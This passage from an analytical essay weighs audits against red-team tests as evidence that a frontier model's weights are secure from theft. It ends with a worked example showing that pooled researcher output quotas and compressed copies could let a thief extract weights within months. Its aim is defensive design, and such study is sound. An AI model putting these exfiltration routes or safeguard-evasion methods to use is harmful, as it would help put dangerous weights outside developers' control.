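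Even if the ten tests are independent, the 26 per cent figure applies to the next attempt only if that attempt comes from the same population as the first ten. A real attacker doesn't come from a pool of hired testers. Criminals who already have a working exploit for the developer's storage software are much more likely to attack than criminals who don't, and they can wait until a migration or a holiday weekend makes the job easier.

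### Estimating what remains undiscovered

Even when testers fail to reach the weights, their smaller findings are useful, because the rate at which new weaknesses turn up is a clue to how many are left. If the latest testers keep reporting weaknesses that others have already reported, there may be few left for testers like them to find. If nearly everything they report is new, there are probably many more.

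Good–Turing estimation estimates the chance that the next finding will be a new weakness by dividing the number of weaknesses found exactly once by the total number of findings, counting duplicates. If several teams attack identical copies of a system and submit 40 findings, and ten of the weaknesses appear only once, the estimated chance is 10/40, or 25 per cent. If just one weakness had appeared only once, it would be 2.5 per cent.

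The university's ten testers did much worse than that. They submitted 69 valid findings. Eight testers found one particular flaw and six found another. The remaining 55 findings covered 47 flaws, so at least 39 flaws were each found by only one tester. The estimate is therefore at least 39/69, or 57 per cent. It is crude with so few testers, but an eleventh would very probably have found something new.

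In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the method to software testing. He quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent, and replies that testing can at least estimate the probability that there are none. Ecologists face the same problem when they have caught some of the insects in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. Böhme's "species" are the different paths a program can take through its code.

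In his example, an automated tester called a fuzzer fed randomly altered image files to a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million files, 447 paths through the code had each been triggered by only one file, so the estimated chance that the next file would trigger a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours it was less than one in a million, and the fuzzer had caused no crashes. Since a new kind of crash would also count as a new path, the same figure is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next file would cause a new kind of crash.

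That sounds very reassuring, but the fuzzer was trying well over a thousand files a second, and at that speed Böhme's estimate implied a new path about every 15 minutes. An attacker can run a fuzzer too. The estimate also depends on assumptions that are harder to meet for a red team than for a fuzzer:

- It covers only what this kind of tester could find. Böhme is explicit that his figures apply only to the files his fuzzer could generate, and a red team that never enters the building produces no estimate about the building.
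- Future testing has to resemble past testing. Ten minutes into one run, a related method predicted that the fuzzer would have covered 72 per cent of the code after 15 minutes. The fuzzer adapted its search and reached 83 per cent. People adapt more than fuzzers do.
- Testers must be able to find the same weakness twice. If the developer repairs everything one team finds before the next team starts, there are no duplicates to count, and the estimate comes out far too high.

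The last of these is a practical problem for developers, who won't want to leave a known hole open for the sake of an estimate. A developer could keep an unrepaired copy of the system, without the real weights, for later teams to attack. Even without a proper estimate, a reader can ask how many of the latest team's findings were new. If most of them were, the team may have failed to reach the weights only because it ran out of time.

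### Flaws that only the attacker knows

Good–Turing estimation is least informative about weaknesses that an ordinary tester has almost no chance of finding, and these may make up most of a state's stock of zero-days. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (RAND, 2017), Ablon examined 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private research group that served as a stand-in for a state. The underlying flaws remained publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, while another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years.

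Outsiders seldom found the same flaws. In a typical year, they discovered and published 5.7 per cent of the flaws the group held, and in a typical 90-day period, 0.87 per cent. The attack phase of an EU bank test lasts at least about 90 days. If a hired team has around a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw that a state plans to use, its failure lowers a 50 per cent chance that such a flaw exists to 49.7 per cent.

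That may be unfair to the team, which can study one developer's software much more closely than the average researcher can. But the 0.87 per cent reflects the efforts of everyone in the world who was looking for flaws and willing to publish them. It leaves out flaws that another intelligence service found and kept secret. Ablon would have preferred to compare several private collections, and warns that the results apply only to collections like this one.

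The study also predates AI tools that can search for flaws on their own, and there is good reason to think 5.7 per cent is now too low for some software. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a developer who sees the Linux kernel's private security reports. Reports to the list rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day in the two years to April 2026. Most of the recent reports were correct, and every day two people reported the same bug, which Tarreau said had "never happened before". The Linux kernel documentation now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, has also complained about the duplicates, according to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026).

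Old flaws are also being found faster. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 89,749 newly published vulnerability records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Among bugs whose faulty code they could date, severe ones at least ten years old appeared six to eleven times as often per month from July to October as in 2025. Some of these must have been the kind of long-lived flaw a state might have been saving. Few records name the tool that found the bug, so it isn't clear how much of the increase is due to AI.

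None of this gives a figure to replace 5.7 per cent, which Lbath and colleagues still cite. The reports of duplicates come from the Linux kernel, whose code anyone can read, whereas 123 of the 207 exploits in the RAND study attacked closed-source software. Duplicates are also easiest to find among bugs that AI can easily detect. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three other models on six bugs linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, with three attempts per bug. The best of the three found its target in five of 18 attempts, the second in one, and the third in none. Those were the models of May 2026, and today's would presumably do better, but the results are a reason not to assume that one AI will find whatever another has found.

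Faster discovery probably has not left states short of flaws, either. Lbath and colleagues saw no sign that the supply was running out in the code they could date, and a state can use the same AI tools to replace the flaws it loses. Flaws that are still secret after a year of heavy AI searching may be the ones that a red team using those tools is least likely to find.

AI may well have made the 2017 figures obsolete, but even if the rate has risen tenfold, to 57 per cent a year, a three-month test would provide little evidence about a state's best zero-day. At a steady pace, 57 per cent a year is about 19 per cent in 90 days, and a failed test with that much power would cut a 50 per cent chance only to 45 per cent.

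### From a hired team to a state

Undisclosed flaws are only one of a state's advantages. The US Defense Department has more experience than anyone in hiring teams to imitate foreign intelligence services. According to *FY19 Cybersecurity* (2019), from the department's operational test office, DOT&E, most of the NSA-certified red teams it used worked at the level of a moderate threat or below, and none could routinely work at the level of an advanced state. The office warned that tests without a realistic enemy might leave network operators with "a false sense of confidence". Three years later, DOT&E reported that shortages of staff and resources still limited its ability to portray states. An AI company that says it has hired a team able to imitate an advanced state should therefore explain how it knows the team can do so.

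Time accounts for part of the gap. DOT&E also ran operations in which red teams stayed on a network longer than usual, and they found critical flaws that earlier tests had missed. But a state can begin years before it chooses a target. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital implants. A state that has already put an implant in a common brand of network equipment may already have a way into the building's network when it becomes interested in model M.

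A lawful test can't reproduce that preparation. Testers can't use threats or bribes, secretly alter chips at a factory that serves hundreds of other customers, or get an agent through a genuine hiring process and leave her there for three years. RAND also expects the most capable states to have methods that security experts don't know about, since states have developed new kinds of attack years or decades before others discovered them. The power of any test against those methods is close to zero, because nobody on the team would think to try them.

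The usual reply is that the developer can give testers the access a state might gain through crime. A bribe might buy an administrator's password, so the developer gives the testers one. A tampered chip might let a spy read one machine's memory, so the developer lets the testers read it too. The test then starts after the steps that rely on the state's secret advantage, and ordinary professionals may have a reasonable chance of finding any weaknesses in the remaining defences.

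There is some evidence that this kind of help works. ARTEMIS, an AI agent built by Lin and colleagues, missed four flaws that the human testers had found, but it found each of them at least once when the researchers gave it hints of varying detail. They concluded that the agent had the technical skill to exploit the flaws and had mainly failed to recognise where to look. A red team may likewise fail because it lacks information that a state would have. If so, supplying that information makes the test much more powerful. If it raised the test's power to detect a state's routes from 10 to 40 per cent, a failed attack would lower the estimated chance that such a route exists from 50 per cent to 38 per cent, instead of to 47.

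The researchers could write those hints only because people had already found the flaws. A developer can't give a hint about a flaw or method it doesn't know about. It also has to guess which advantages a state would combine. If testers fail with one administrator's password, that may be little evidence that a state would fail after recruiting two administrators, or one administrator and the engineer who reviews the alerts.

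If testers are given an administrator's account and control of one machine and their attack still fails, the result supports the claim that a state with the same access would also have trouble removing the weights. It doesn't show how hard it would be for the state to gain further access. A developer making a claim about leading states should therefore specify the access it assumes they have and provide separate evidence about how a state might obtain more.

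## Where each kind of evidence fits in a claims-arguments-evidence case

Suppose an auditor confirms that two people approved every copy of model M's weights, and a skilled red team tries to steal the weights and fails. Both reports could be accurate even if a technician could unscrew a backup disk and carry it out of the building. The developer therefore has to explain why the two reports support the claim that thieves will probably fail. A claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) case sets out that explanation step by step so that a reviewer can look for gaps.

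### Five kinds of step

An assurance case is a safety case broadened to cover other properties, such as security. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derives a set of standard steps, or "blocks", from the structure of real assurance cases. Each block connects a parent claim to the subclaims or evidence below it, and usually has a side-claim that must be true for the step to be valid. The examples here use the earlier claim that ten criminals with $1 million and six months have at most a 5 per cent chance of stealing the weights.

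| Block | What the writer does | Example for model M | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "M's weights are secure" becomes the 5 per cent claim about ten criminals | The precise claim covers what the reader cares about |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | The criminals fail over the network, inside the building and through suppliers | There are no other routes, and no combination of these works |
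| Substitution | Moves from one object or property to another | A replica of the storage system resists attack, so the live system does too | The two are alike in every way that matters to an attacker |
| Calculation | Works out one value from others | Three operations with a 5 per cent chance each give a 14 per cent chance of theft | The operations are independent, and there are only three |
| Evidence incorporation | Ties a claim to a piece of evidence | The auditor's report shows two approvals for every logged copy | The report is genuine and concerns the system that holds M |

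After writing down a side-claim, the developer may notice that the case doesn't need it. In the calculation, the operations might well not be independent. The developer can instead add the three chances together to get an upper limit of 15 per cent, which holds however the operations are related, provided that 5 per cent is the overall chance for each. This limit is one percentage point higher than the figure that assumes independence, but the developer no longer has to defend that doubtful assumption.

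Assurance 2.0 is a stricter version of CAE. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask that the parent claim follow necessarily from the subclaims and side-claim together. "A red team failed, so criminals will fail" doesn't meet that standard. Such a step makes the parent claim more likely without guaranteeing it, so the writer should label it inductive and take extra care over it.

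Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what the evidence is from what it means. "All 1,000 copies in the log had two approvals" is a measured claim. "Nobody can copy the weights alone" is a useful claim, and it doesn't follow from the measured one, because a thief could make a copy that never reaches the log. To judge how strongly a piece of evidence *E* supports a useful claim *C*, one of the measures they list takes the logarithm of this ratio:

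P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)

The ratio gives the number of times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. It puts audits and red-team tests on the same scale. Suppose an auditor would give a clean report to 95 per cent of developers whose weights nobody can copy alone, and to 80 per cent of developers whose weights somebody can. The ratio is about 1.2, so the clean report means little. (These figures are invented, but all six scanning companies in the payment-card experiment certified a shop with serious flaws, which suggests that some certificates have a ratio close to 1.)

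For a failed red-team attack, with *C* as the claim that no exploitable route exists, the ratio is 1/(1 − *w*), where *w* is the power of the test. The ratio is 2.5 for a test with 60 per cent power and 1.1 for one with 10 per cent power, which is slightly lower than the mediocre audit's.

### Control evidence starts at the bottom

An auditor's report supports a claim that a control exists and, if the report covers a period, that the control operated. A developer that wants to argue from there to the failure of the criminals might write something like this:

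- **Claim:** The criminals have at most a 5 per cent chance of stealing a usable copy of M.
  - **Side-claim:** The developer's list of attack routes is complete.
  - **Subclaim:** The controls on each listed route would stop the criminals.
    - **Side-claim:** The controls cover the whole route and are strong enough.
    - **Side-claim:** Controls that back each other up would not fail together.
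    - **Subclaim:** Each control operated throughout the year.
      - **Evidence:** Auditors' reports and a full check of the logs.

The auditors' work supports only the last subclaim. The three side-claims need other evidence, and if any of them is false, the criminals could succeed even if every audit is correct.

If the list of attack routes is incomplete, the developer may have excellent controls on every listed route and none on a missing one. More auditing won't reveal this, because the auditors work from the same list. RAND's catalogue of 38 attack vectors is a sensible place to start. It may be close to complete for attacks by criminals, but it almost certainly isn't for attacks by leading states, which have undisclosed methods.

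Coverage can fail even when the right control is in the right place. Suppose a data centre has a door alarm that brings guards within 20 minutes, but an intruder needs only five minutes to remove a disk. An auditor who tests the alarm every month will correctly report that it works. The developer also needs somebody to compare the two times, which is an engineering question outside the audit.

The side-claim about joint failure matters most when the developer relies on layers of security. If the criminals have a 10 per cent chance of defeating each of two layers independently, they have a 1 per cent chance of defeating both. But if they also have a 5 per cent chance of stealing an account that can switch off both layers, that alone accounts for all the risk the claim allows, even though separate audits of the two layers could both find no problems.

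Proving that one of several redundant layers works is not enough, because nobody knows in advance which one will fail. For a system that is safe if either of two subsystems works, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) therefore calls for three subclaims, one for the case where both work and one for each case where only one does. For M, the developer would have to show that the weight interface alone would stop the criminals, that the hardware limit on outgoing data alone would stop them, and that the two don't interfere with each other. They might interfere if the limit delayed the alerts that the interface sends to the security team. RAND's rule that each layer must hold after all the others have failed covers the single-layer cases but not interference.

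### Red-team evidence can enter in two places

A red team that starts from the internet, pursues the weights by any permitted route and fails has produced evidence about the top claim itself. The developer doesn't need a complete list of routes to use this evidence, because the testers chose their own. It does need to get from "these testers failed to steal a dummy file in May" to "those criminals will fail to steal M during 2027", which takes several substitutions, each with its own side-claim:

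- **Skill:** The testers were at least as capable as the criminals, or received enough help to make up the difference.
- **Scope:** The testers could attempt everything the criminals could, or the developer has other evidence about the routes it excluded.
- **Resemblance:** The system under test was like the one that holds M.
- **Time:** Nothing since the test has weakened the defences or given the criminals better tools.

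The tested system may not resemble the live one if a developer, worried about an outage, gives the testers a replica. Engineers usually build a replica from the official configuration, so it may lack the old service accounts and temporary connections that have built up on the live system, and these are what an intruder hopes to find. A test on the live system avoids this problem but can still use an unrealistic target. If the monitoring software looks for files with M's real name, a dummy file under another name will make the defences look weaker than they are.

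Even if all four side-claims are true, the step is still inductive, because a team that matches the criminals perfectly can miss a route that the criminals later find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites research that questions whether red-teaming of AI models gives reliable and reproducible results. The outcome can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they make and whether the model has access to tools. That research concerns attempts to make models misbehave, but there is no obvious reason for test break-ins to be more reproducible.

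A reader can judge the side-claims only if the report contains the relevant facts. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes questions for anyone who runs a red-teaming exercise, including which threat model it probes, whether it has a time limit, what incentives the participants have, what resources it used, what counts as success and whether others could reproduce it. The answers would be just as useful for a test of weight security. If a report states neither the time limit nor the budget, for example, it gives the reader no support for the side-claim about skill.

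Red-team evidence also belongs lower in the case, under the side-claims that auditors can't support. A team that is free to choose its methods can test whether the list of attack routes is complete. If every technique it used was already listed, that side-claim becomes a little more credible. If it used an unlisted technique, the side-claim is false, even if the attack got nowhere near the weights. Testers can also check side-claims about the layers of defense by trying to defeat one layer alone or looking for an account that controls two.

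For most developers, the adversarial test probably fits better under a side-claim than at the top of the case. At the top, a few person-months of testing would have to represent 60 person-months of criminal effort across every attack route. Under a side-claim, the test has to show much less, and the audits support the part of the argument that needs broad coverage. The developer can still cite the failed attack in support of the top claim, as long as it doesn't count one test as two independent pieces of evidence.

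### Looking for reasons to doubt the claim

People who build a case want it to succeed, so they tend to notice whatever supports it. Assurance 2.0 tries to correct for this with defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of the case. Bloomfield and colleagues let a reviewer attach one to any claim, piece of evidence or step. A defeater can start as a vague doubt ("I think there's a route missing") and become more definite as somebody investigates ("the firm that services the cooling system can reach the storage network").

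If the investigation shows that the cooling firm can reach the network, the developer has to either change the case, and probably the network too, or accept the problem as a residual risk and justify in writing why that risk is tolerable. If the two networks are not connected, the developer has refuted the defeater and can keep it on file for later reviewers who have the same doubt. Until somebody investigates the doubt, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, as does every higher claim that relies on that one, so a single open doubt about the list of routes leaves the whole case unfinished.

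A red team tries to turn doubts about a security claim into demonstrated defeaters. Each attack tests a specific doubt, such as "an intruder on an employee's laptop can reach the storage server". If the attack works, the doubt is confirmed. If a defence stops it, the developer has some reason to reject the doubt. If the team runs out of time, the doubt remains open.

This suggests that a developer should record each attempt in a failed test, rather than report only that the team failed. If defences stopped 22 of 30 attempts, five ran out of time, and three got partway to the weights, the developer should enter 22 defeaters in its case as mostly refuted, five as open, and three as needing a fix. A reviewer would learn much more from this than from a one-line result, and might reasonably refuse to accept the case until someone had returned to the five unfinished attempts.

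Some people build the whole case around doubts. In eliminative argumentation, which Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed, the writer starts from the opposite of the desired claim and tries to refute every reason it might be true. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that a scientist could establish a theory by ruling out the ways it could be false. They illustrate it with a newly installed electric light, which is faulty if the bulb, the switch or the wiring is faulty. An electrician who rules out all three has shown that the light works.

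Eliminative argumentation fits security well because a thief needs only one of the reasons to be true. For M, the starting claim would be "the criminals can steal the weights", and the reasons would include a stolen laptop, a break-in at the data centre and a compromised supplier. However, the list of reasons may be incomplete. In the electrician example, a reviewer objects that the bulb might work today and burn out next month, which nobody had considered. A developer that refutes 38 reasons may likewise have missed a 39th, so the argument still needs a side-claim that the list is complete. The method's advantage is that people who spend their days asking how a theft could happen are more likely to think of the missing reason.

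Bloomfield and colleagues prefer a positive argument, with defeaters used to check it. They also warn against simply inverting a positive argument. The claim that the weights are secure if all the controls work doesn't imply that they are insecure if one control is missing, unless every control is necessary. A missing control removes a reason to believe the weights are secure, whereas a red team that steals the dummy file shows that a thief with the same starting access could succeed.

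| | Control attestation | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim it supports directly | The listed controls exist and, over a period, operated | These testers failed to reach the weights by the routes they tried |
| Side-claims needed to reach "attackers fail" | The list of routes is complete; the controls cover the routes; layers don't fail together | The testers were skilled enough; the scope was wide enough; the tested system resembled the live one; little has changed since |
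| Typical defeater | "An unregistered server holds another copy" | "The team ran out of time before it tried the storage system" |
| Effect of a bad result | A missing control removes support from any claim that relied on it | A successful attack seriously undermines the top claim until the developer repairs the weakness and tests again |
| What outsiders can usually see | The certificate and, under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor's report | Dates, scope, budget and the number of flags reached, but few details of the attacks |

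In the last row, testing is at a disadvantage because its detailed results are harder to publish safely. An auditor can reveal that two-person approval works without helping a thief much, but a full account of how a red team got halfway to the weights would show a thief how to do the same. The public may therefore see only a summary of the test results, though they are the better evidence, and have to rely on a trusted reviewer for the rest.

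Documented controls and adversarial tests are most useful together when they could mislead for different reasons. After one clean audit, a second clean audit by the same firm is likely whether or not the weights are secure, so it adds little evidence. If the weights were insecure, a failed attack by a strong team would be less likely than the second clean audit, so it adds more.

### A precedent from misuse safeguards

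*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) provides a precedent for using red-team results in an AI safety case. It imagines a developer whose AI assistant could help a novice with less than $30,000 and little relevant experience cause large-scale harm. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, put filters around it and banned users who keep making such requests. The developer wants to show that the remaining risk is below a threshold.

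Its red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each tester takes. It then uses those times to estimate how much the safeguards slow a novice down. Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests and would make two a day with an unprotected model, which takes 30 days. If getting round the safeguards for all 60 takes another 90 days, the novice reaches on day 120 the chance of success that he would otherwise have had on day 30. Many novices would have given up by then. The annual risk is:

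*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. The safeguards work by lowering *p*(*t*). Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and most of its inputs come from expert judgement.

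In this case, the red team's results support a claim that the evaluation is conservative, meaning that it doesn't overstate the safeguards. That claim depends on four others: the requests are typical of what a novice would ask, the tested safeguards are no stronger than the real ones, the testers are better than novices, and the model behaves in the test as it would in use. To support the claim about the testers, the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. It also avoids training the safeguards on the testers' queries, except through its normal patching, so that the safeguards don't become good at stopping only these testers.

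A reader can see where to disagree. For example, the developer patches the safeguards every 24 hours in real use, but in the test it patches them after every three successful requests or 24 hours. This should make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The developer replies that, according to experts, novices wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. A sceptic can reject that judgement and still accept the rest of the case.

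Two of the methods would transfer directly to weight security. In the first, a separate team tests how easily users can get around account bans, so that constant bans don't keep the main team from finding other weaknesses. In the second, experts adjust the result to account for illegal tactics that the testers couldn't use. A developer could make the same adjustment for bribery by stating how much easier an attack would become with a bribed administrator.

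Other parts of the method would not survive the change of subject:

- **Time to respond.** The imaginary developer keeps testing after launch and allows itself a month to fix a new weakness. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after all the safeguards failed, because novices need time and continued access. A developer can't withdraw a stolen file, so it has to stop the thief before the copy leaves. Clymer and colleagues leave threats that move too fast for a patch as an open question, and theft of weights is an extreme example.
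- **The quality of the testers.** It is fairly easy to hire people who are better than a novice with $30,000. It is expensive to match ten professional criminals, and nobody can hire a match for a leading intelligence agency. Clymer and colleagues also need testers who are better than novices only on average, since their risk comes from many attempts. With weights, one unusually good attacker is enough.
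- **The data.** Testers who attack a chatbot succeed again and again, which gives the developer a curve of successes against time. Testers who attack a weight store may never succeed. The developer then knows only that the job takes longer than they had, so it should at least record how long they took to reach each intermediate flag.

The misuse case also depends on weight security. It includes the claim that the safeguards will stay in place, partly because nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. Somebody who stole the weights would be able to remove them, so a developer that used this case for a real model would have to support that claim with a second case about theft.

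### Accidents and adversaries

Safety cases come from industries that worry mostly about accidents. A serious objection to using them against thieves is that an attacker studies a system to find its weakest point. Two pumps may rarely break on the same day, but an intruder will work hard to make two layers of defence fail together. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from the record of thousands of valves, but a record of how often a defence fails is no longer a guide when a thief learns which defence the estimate covers and can go round it.

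Safety specialists have also been wary of the move. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to bring them together. They cite a 2017 paper by Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly, which found "practical challenges in moving to security cases" and significant differences between the two fields.

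Supporters of security assurance cases reply that the structure of claims, arguments and evidence doesn't depend on what causes the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby intend Assurance 2.0 for "safety or other critical properties". Others have hoped for a single case that covers safety, security and reliability, though there is little evidence that this works in practice. A case can also account for the adversary. Its top claim can name a class of attacker, as the nuclear regulator's design basis threat does. Its reviewers can search for defeaters as an enemy would, and a red team can adapt to the defences it meets.

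These replies seem good enough for criminals, whose methods are mostly known and whose resources a developer can roughly match in a test. They are much weaker for leading states, because nobody can list all the routes a state might use or hire testers with comparable abilities. The objection is a strong reason to distrust any number that assumes independent failures or a stable rate of attack, but it gives little reason to abandon the tree of claims. Without the tree, a developer would still make the same assumptions, and a reviewer would have more trouble finding them.

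Feakins and colleagues also criticize draft safety cases for frontier AI. One supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack with evidence alone, and no argument connecting the two. The equivalent for weights would be the claim "the criminals will fail", followed by a red-team report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also distinguishes between testing security measures and proving that they are sufficient. It asks developers to prove sufficiency in advance, or at least to give evidence that the measures are probably sufficient, with a stated level of confidence. Developers that only described tests earned partial credit, and none of the 12 scored above half marks on this point. No security test could prove sufficiency, so the request for evidence with a stated level of confidence is more useful. A developer that has written out its side-claims is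 in a good position to meet that request.

Feakins and colleagues also object that these cases focus on the moment of deployment. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash during tests. The point is especially relevant to weights, which a thief can copy from the training cluster months before any customer uses the model. A case that begins at launch leaves out that period, so the developer should have a case ready before training starts.

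Their last worry is "paper safety", where a company writes the case to justify a decision it has already made. Defeaters offer some protection, but only if somebody with no stake in the launch can add them and the developer can't delete them. A reviewer could ask to see the defeaters that led to a change in the system. If there are none, either the developer made no mistakes that needed fixing or nobody looked seriously for them.

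## A worked example: can researchers' access leak the weights?

One subclaim in the case for model M might be that researchers with output-limited access cannot extract a useful copy of a 1 terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model within two years. The developer, auditor and red team in this example are invented, but the limits come from RAND's SL3 benchmark.

Researchers who study a model often need to run their own code on its weights, and code that can read the weights can usually copy them. One of RAND's solutions is to let researchers upload any code they like to a secure server that holds the weights, but to limit how much data comes back out. It suggests these figures:

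- Total output stays below 1 per cent of the size of the weights a year.
- Each approved researcher gets a quota of 1 GB a month.
- No more than a fixed number of accounts, such as 50, have a quota.
- The developer assumes that the "effective" size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their stored size.

RAND offers the figures as examples, and a security team could choose others. Suppose this developer sets up 50 accounts, each with a 1 GB quota, and assumes that the quotas will satisfy the 1 per cent rule.

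### How small a useful copy can be

The effective size is the size of the smallest copy a thief would still find useful. RAND gives two reasons why it may be much smaller than the stored file. Models still work fairly well with 4 bits per weight, and many models consist of specialised parts, so a quarter of the weights might be dangerous on its own. If the developer stores M at 16 bits per weight, each of these could shrink the copy to a quarter of its size. Together they would bring 1 TB down to 62.5 GB, more than a tenfold reduction.

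A thief can compress the weights further by accepting a damaged copy and repairing it with extra training. Brown and colleagues estimate that this makes compression of 16 to 100 times possible. Their evidence for the lower end is decent, though it comes from a small model. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights about 16-fold, and after repair it scored 54.9 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 61.2 per cent at only about sevenfold compression, but that model received a twentieth as much repair training.

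The evidence for more extreme compression is mostly a measure of how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. The researchers didn't fully test what the compressed version of the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, could do. A hundredfold reduction is therefore unproven for a frontier model, but a developer would be unwise to assume it's impossible.

### Fifty quotas added together

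If the effective size is *S* gigabytes and *n* accounts each take *q* gigabytes a month, the theft lasts *S*/(*nq*) months. With RAND's tenfold discount, *S* is 100.

| Size of a useful copy | One account, 1 GB a month | 50 accounts, 1 GB a month each | All accounts together, 10 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB (no discount) | 83 years | 20 months | 100 years |
| 100 GB (tenfold) | 100 months | 2 months | 10 years |
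| 62.5 GB (16-fold) | 63 months | 5 to 6 weeks | 6 years |
| 10 GB (hundredfold) | 10 months | 6 days | 1 year |

One researcher would need 100 months, or more than eight years, to take 100 GB. Five accounts working together could take it in 20 months, which is enough to refute the subclaim, and fifty would need only two months. The subclaim would fail even without the discount, because 50 accounts could remove the whole uncompressed file within the two years.

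The 1 per cent rule would allow only 10 GB a year in total. The quotas add up to 600 GB a year, 60 times as much, and a single researcher who used a full quota every month would take 12 GB and break the rule alone. The developer has adopted two RAND suggestions that conflict for a model of this size.

RAND also gives an example of a server that returns no more than 400 KB an hour, or about 890 bits a second. RAND estimates that a researcher can read about 100 bits a second, so the server's limit is nearly nine times that rate. An engineer who confused bits with bytes and set the limit to 890 bytes a second would let out up to eight times the intended amount of data, so an auditor should measure the flow as well as read the setting.

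### Two sound reports and a false claim

The developer now collects its evidence:

- **Subclaim:** Researchers with output-limited access cannot extract a useful copy of M within two years.
  - **Control evidence:** An auditor confirms that all 50 accounts have a quota of 1 GB a month. She samples the logs and finds no account that went over it, and no record that anyone granted an exception.
  - **Test evidence:** A red team receives one researcher's credentials and the source code of the quota system. It spends three months trying to get more than 3 GB out, and fails.

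Suppose both reports are as good as they could be. The auditor checks all 600 monthly totals for the year instead of a sample, and compares them with a separate record of network traffic. The red team is so skilled that it would certainly have found any way past the quota. The subclaim is still false, because five accounts could each take 1 GB a month for 20 months without breaking any rule that the auditor or the red team checked.

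The mistake is easy to miss because "researchers" can mean each researcher alone or several together. The evidence shows that no single researcher can take a useful copy, but a reader would reasonably understand the subclaim to mean that researchers can't do it together either. That broader claim depends on a side-claim that accounts will not combine their output, which nobody examined. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't help, because the findings in both reports would be the same whether or not five accounts could work together. On this question, the likelihood ratio from the previous section is therefore 1.

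Five researchers may be unlikely to conspire, especially if staff are screened, but an intruder who can steal five people's credentials doesn't need conspirators. One who took over the system that issues accounts might control all 50. In Brown and colleagues' model of theft through a public API, doubling the number of accounts halves the time needed. RAND also wants monitoring at SL3 to add up activity across all users, so that it can detect an attack from many fictitious accounts.

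### Capping the total

Even if the developer cut the number of accounts to ten, someone using all of them could still take 100 GB in ten months. The developer would have to cut the number to four for the theft to take more than two years. It could instead keep 50 accounts and cut each quota to less than 83 MB a month, but that would work only as long as nobody created another account.

Changing the weights is not a promising fix either. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this made the compressed copy only 3 to 10 per cent more costly to make. They also tried disguising the weights at regular intervals, so that pieces taken at different times wouldn't fit together. A thief could undo the disguise for a single layer, although recovering the whole model looked much harder.

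A better fix is to limit the total amount of data released, whoever asks for it. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, whatever method they use. The developer no longer has to argue about how many people might conspire or how many passwords an intruder might steal.

The 1 per cent rule would let out 20 GB over two years. That is safe if a useful copy takes up 100 GB, but not if a hundredfold compression works and the copy takes up 10 GB. RAND's figure of 400 KB an hour does better if it applies to all the servers together, because it comes to about 3.5 GB a year. The repaired subclaim might be:

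> During 2027 and 2028, the servers on which researchers can run code on M's weights will send out a combined total of no more than 400 KB an hour, or about 7 GB over the two years. A thief with a copy of M no larger than 7 GB could not restore most of M's performance for less than a tenth of what M cost to train. Researchers with output-limited access therefore cannot extract a useful copy through these servers, however many accounts they control.

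The new limit gives each of the 50 researchers about 6 MB a month if they share it equally, less than 1 per cent of the old quota. That is enough for nearly 2,000 pages of plain text, but not for large recordings of the model's internal activity. Thiergart and colleagues suggest analysing such data inside the protected environment and sending out only the results. For researchers who need more freedom, RAND suggests a computer with no outside connections, in a room that no electronic storage may enter or leave. The developer would need a separate claim about those researchers, because they would have a different kind of access.

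The repaired subclaim relies on a fixed cap, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a theft. Some other limits mainly help defenders notice one. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company had introduced "preliminary" controls on outgoing data and could block suspicious traffic when it detected unusual bandwidth use. Such a system could catch someone copying the weights quickly, but it might never flag five accounts that stayed within their normal quotas.

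### Evidence for the repaired claim

The repaired subclaim depends on four things, and the developer needs evidence for each.

| What has to be true | Control evidence | Test evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
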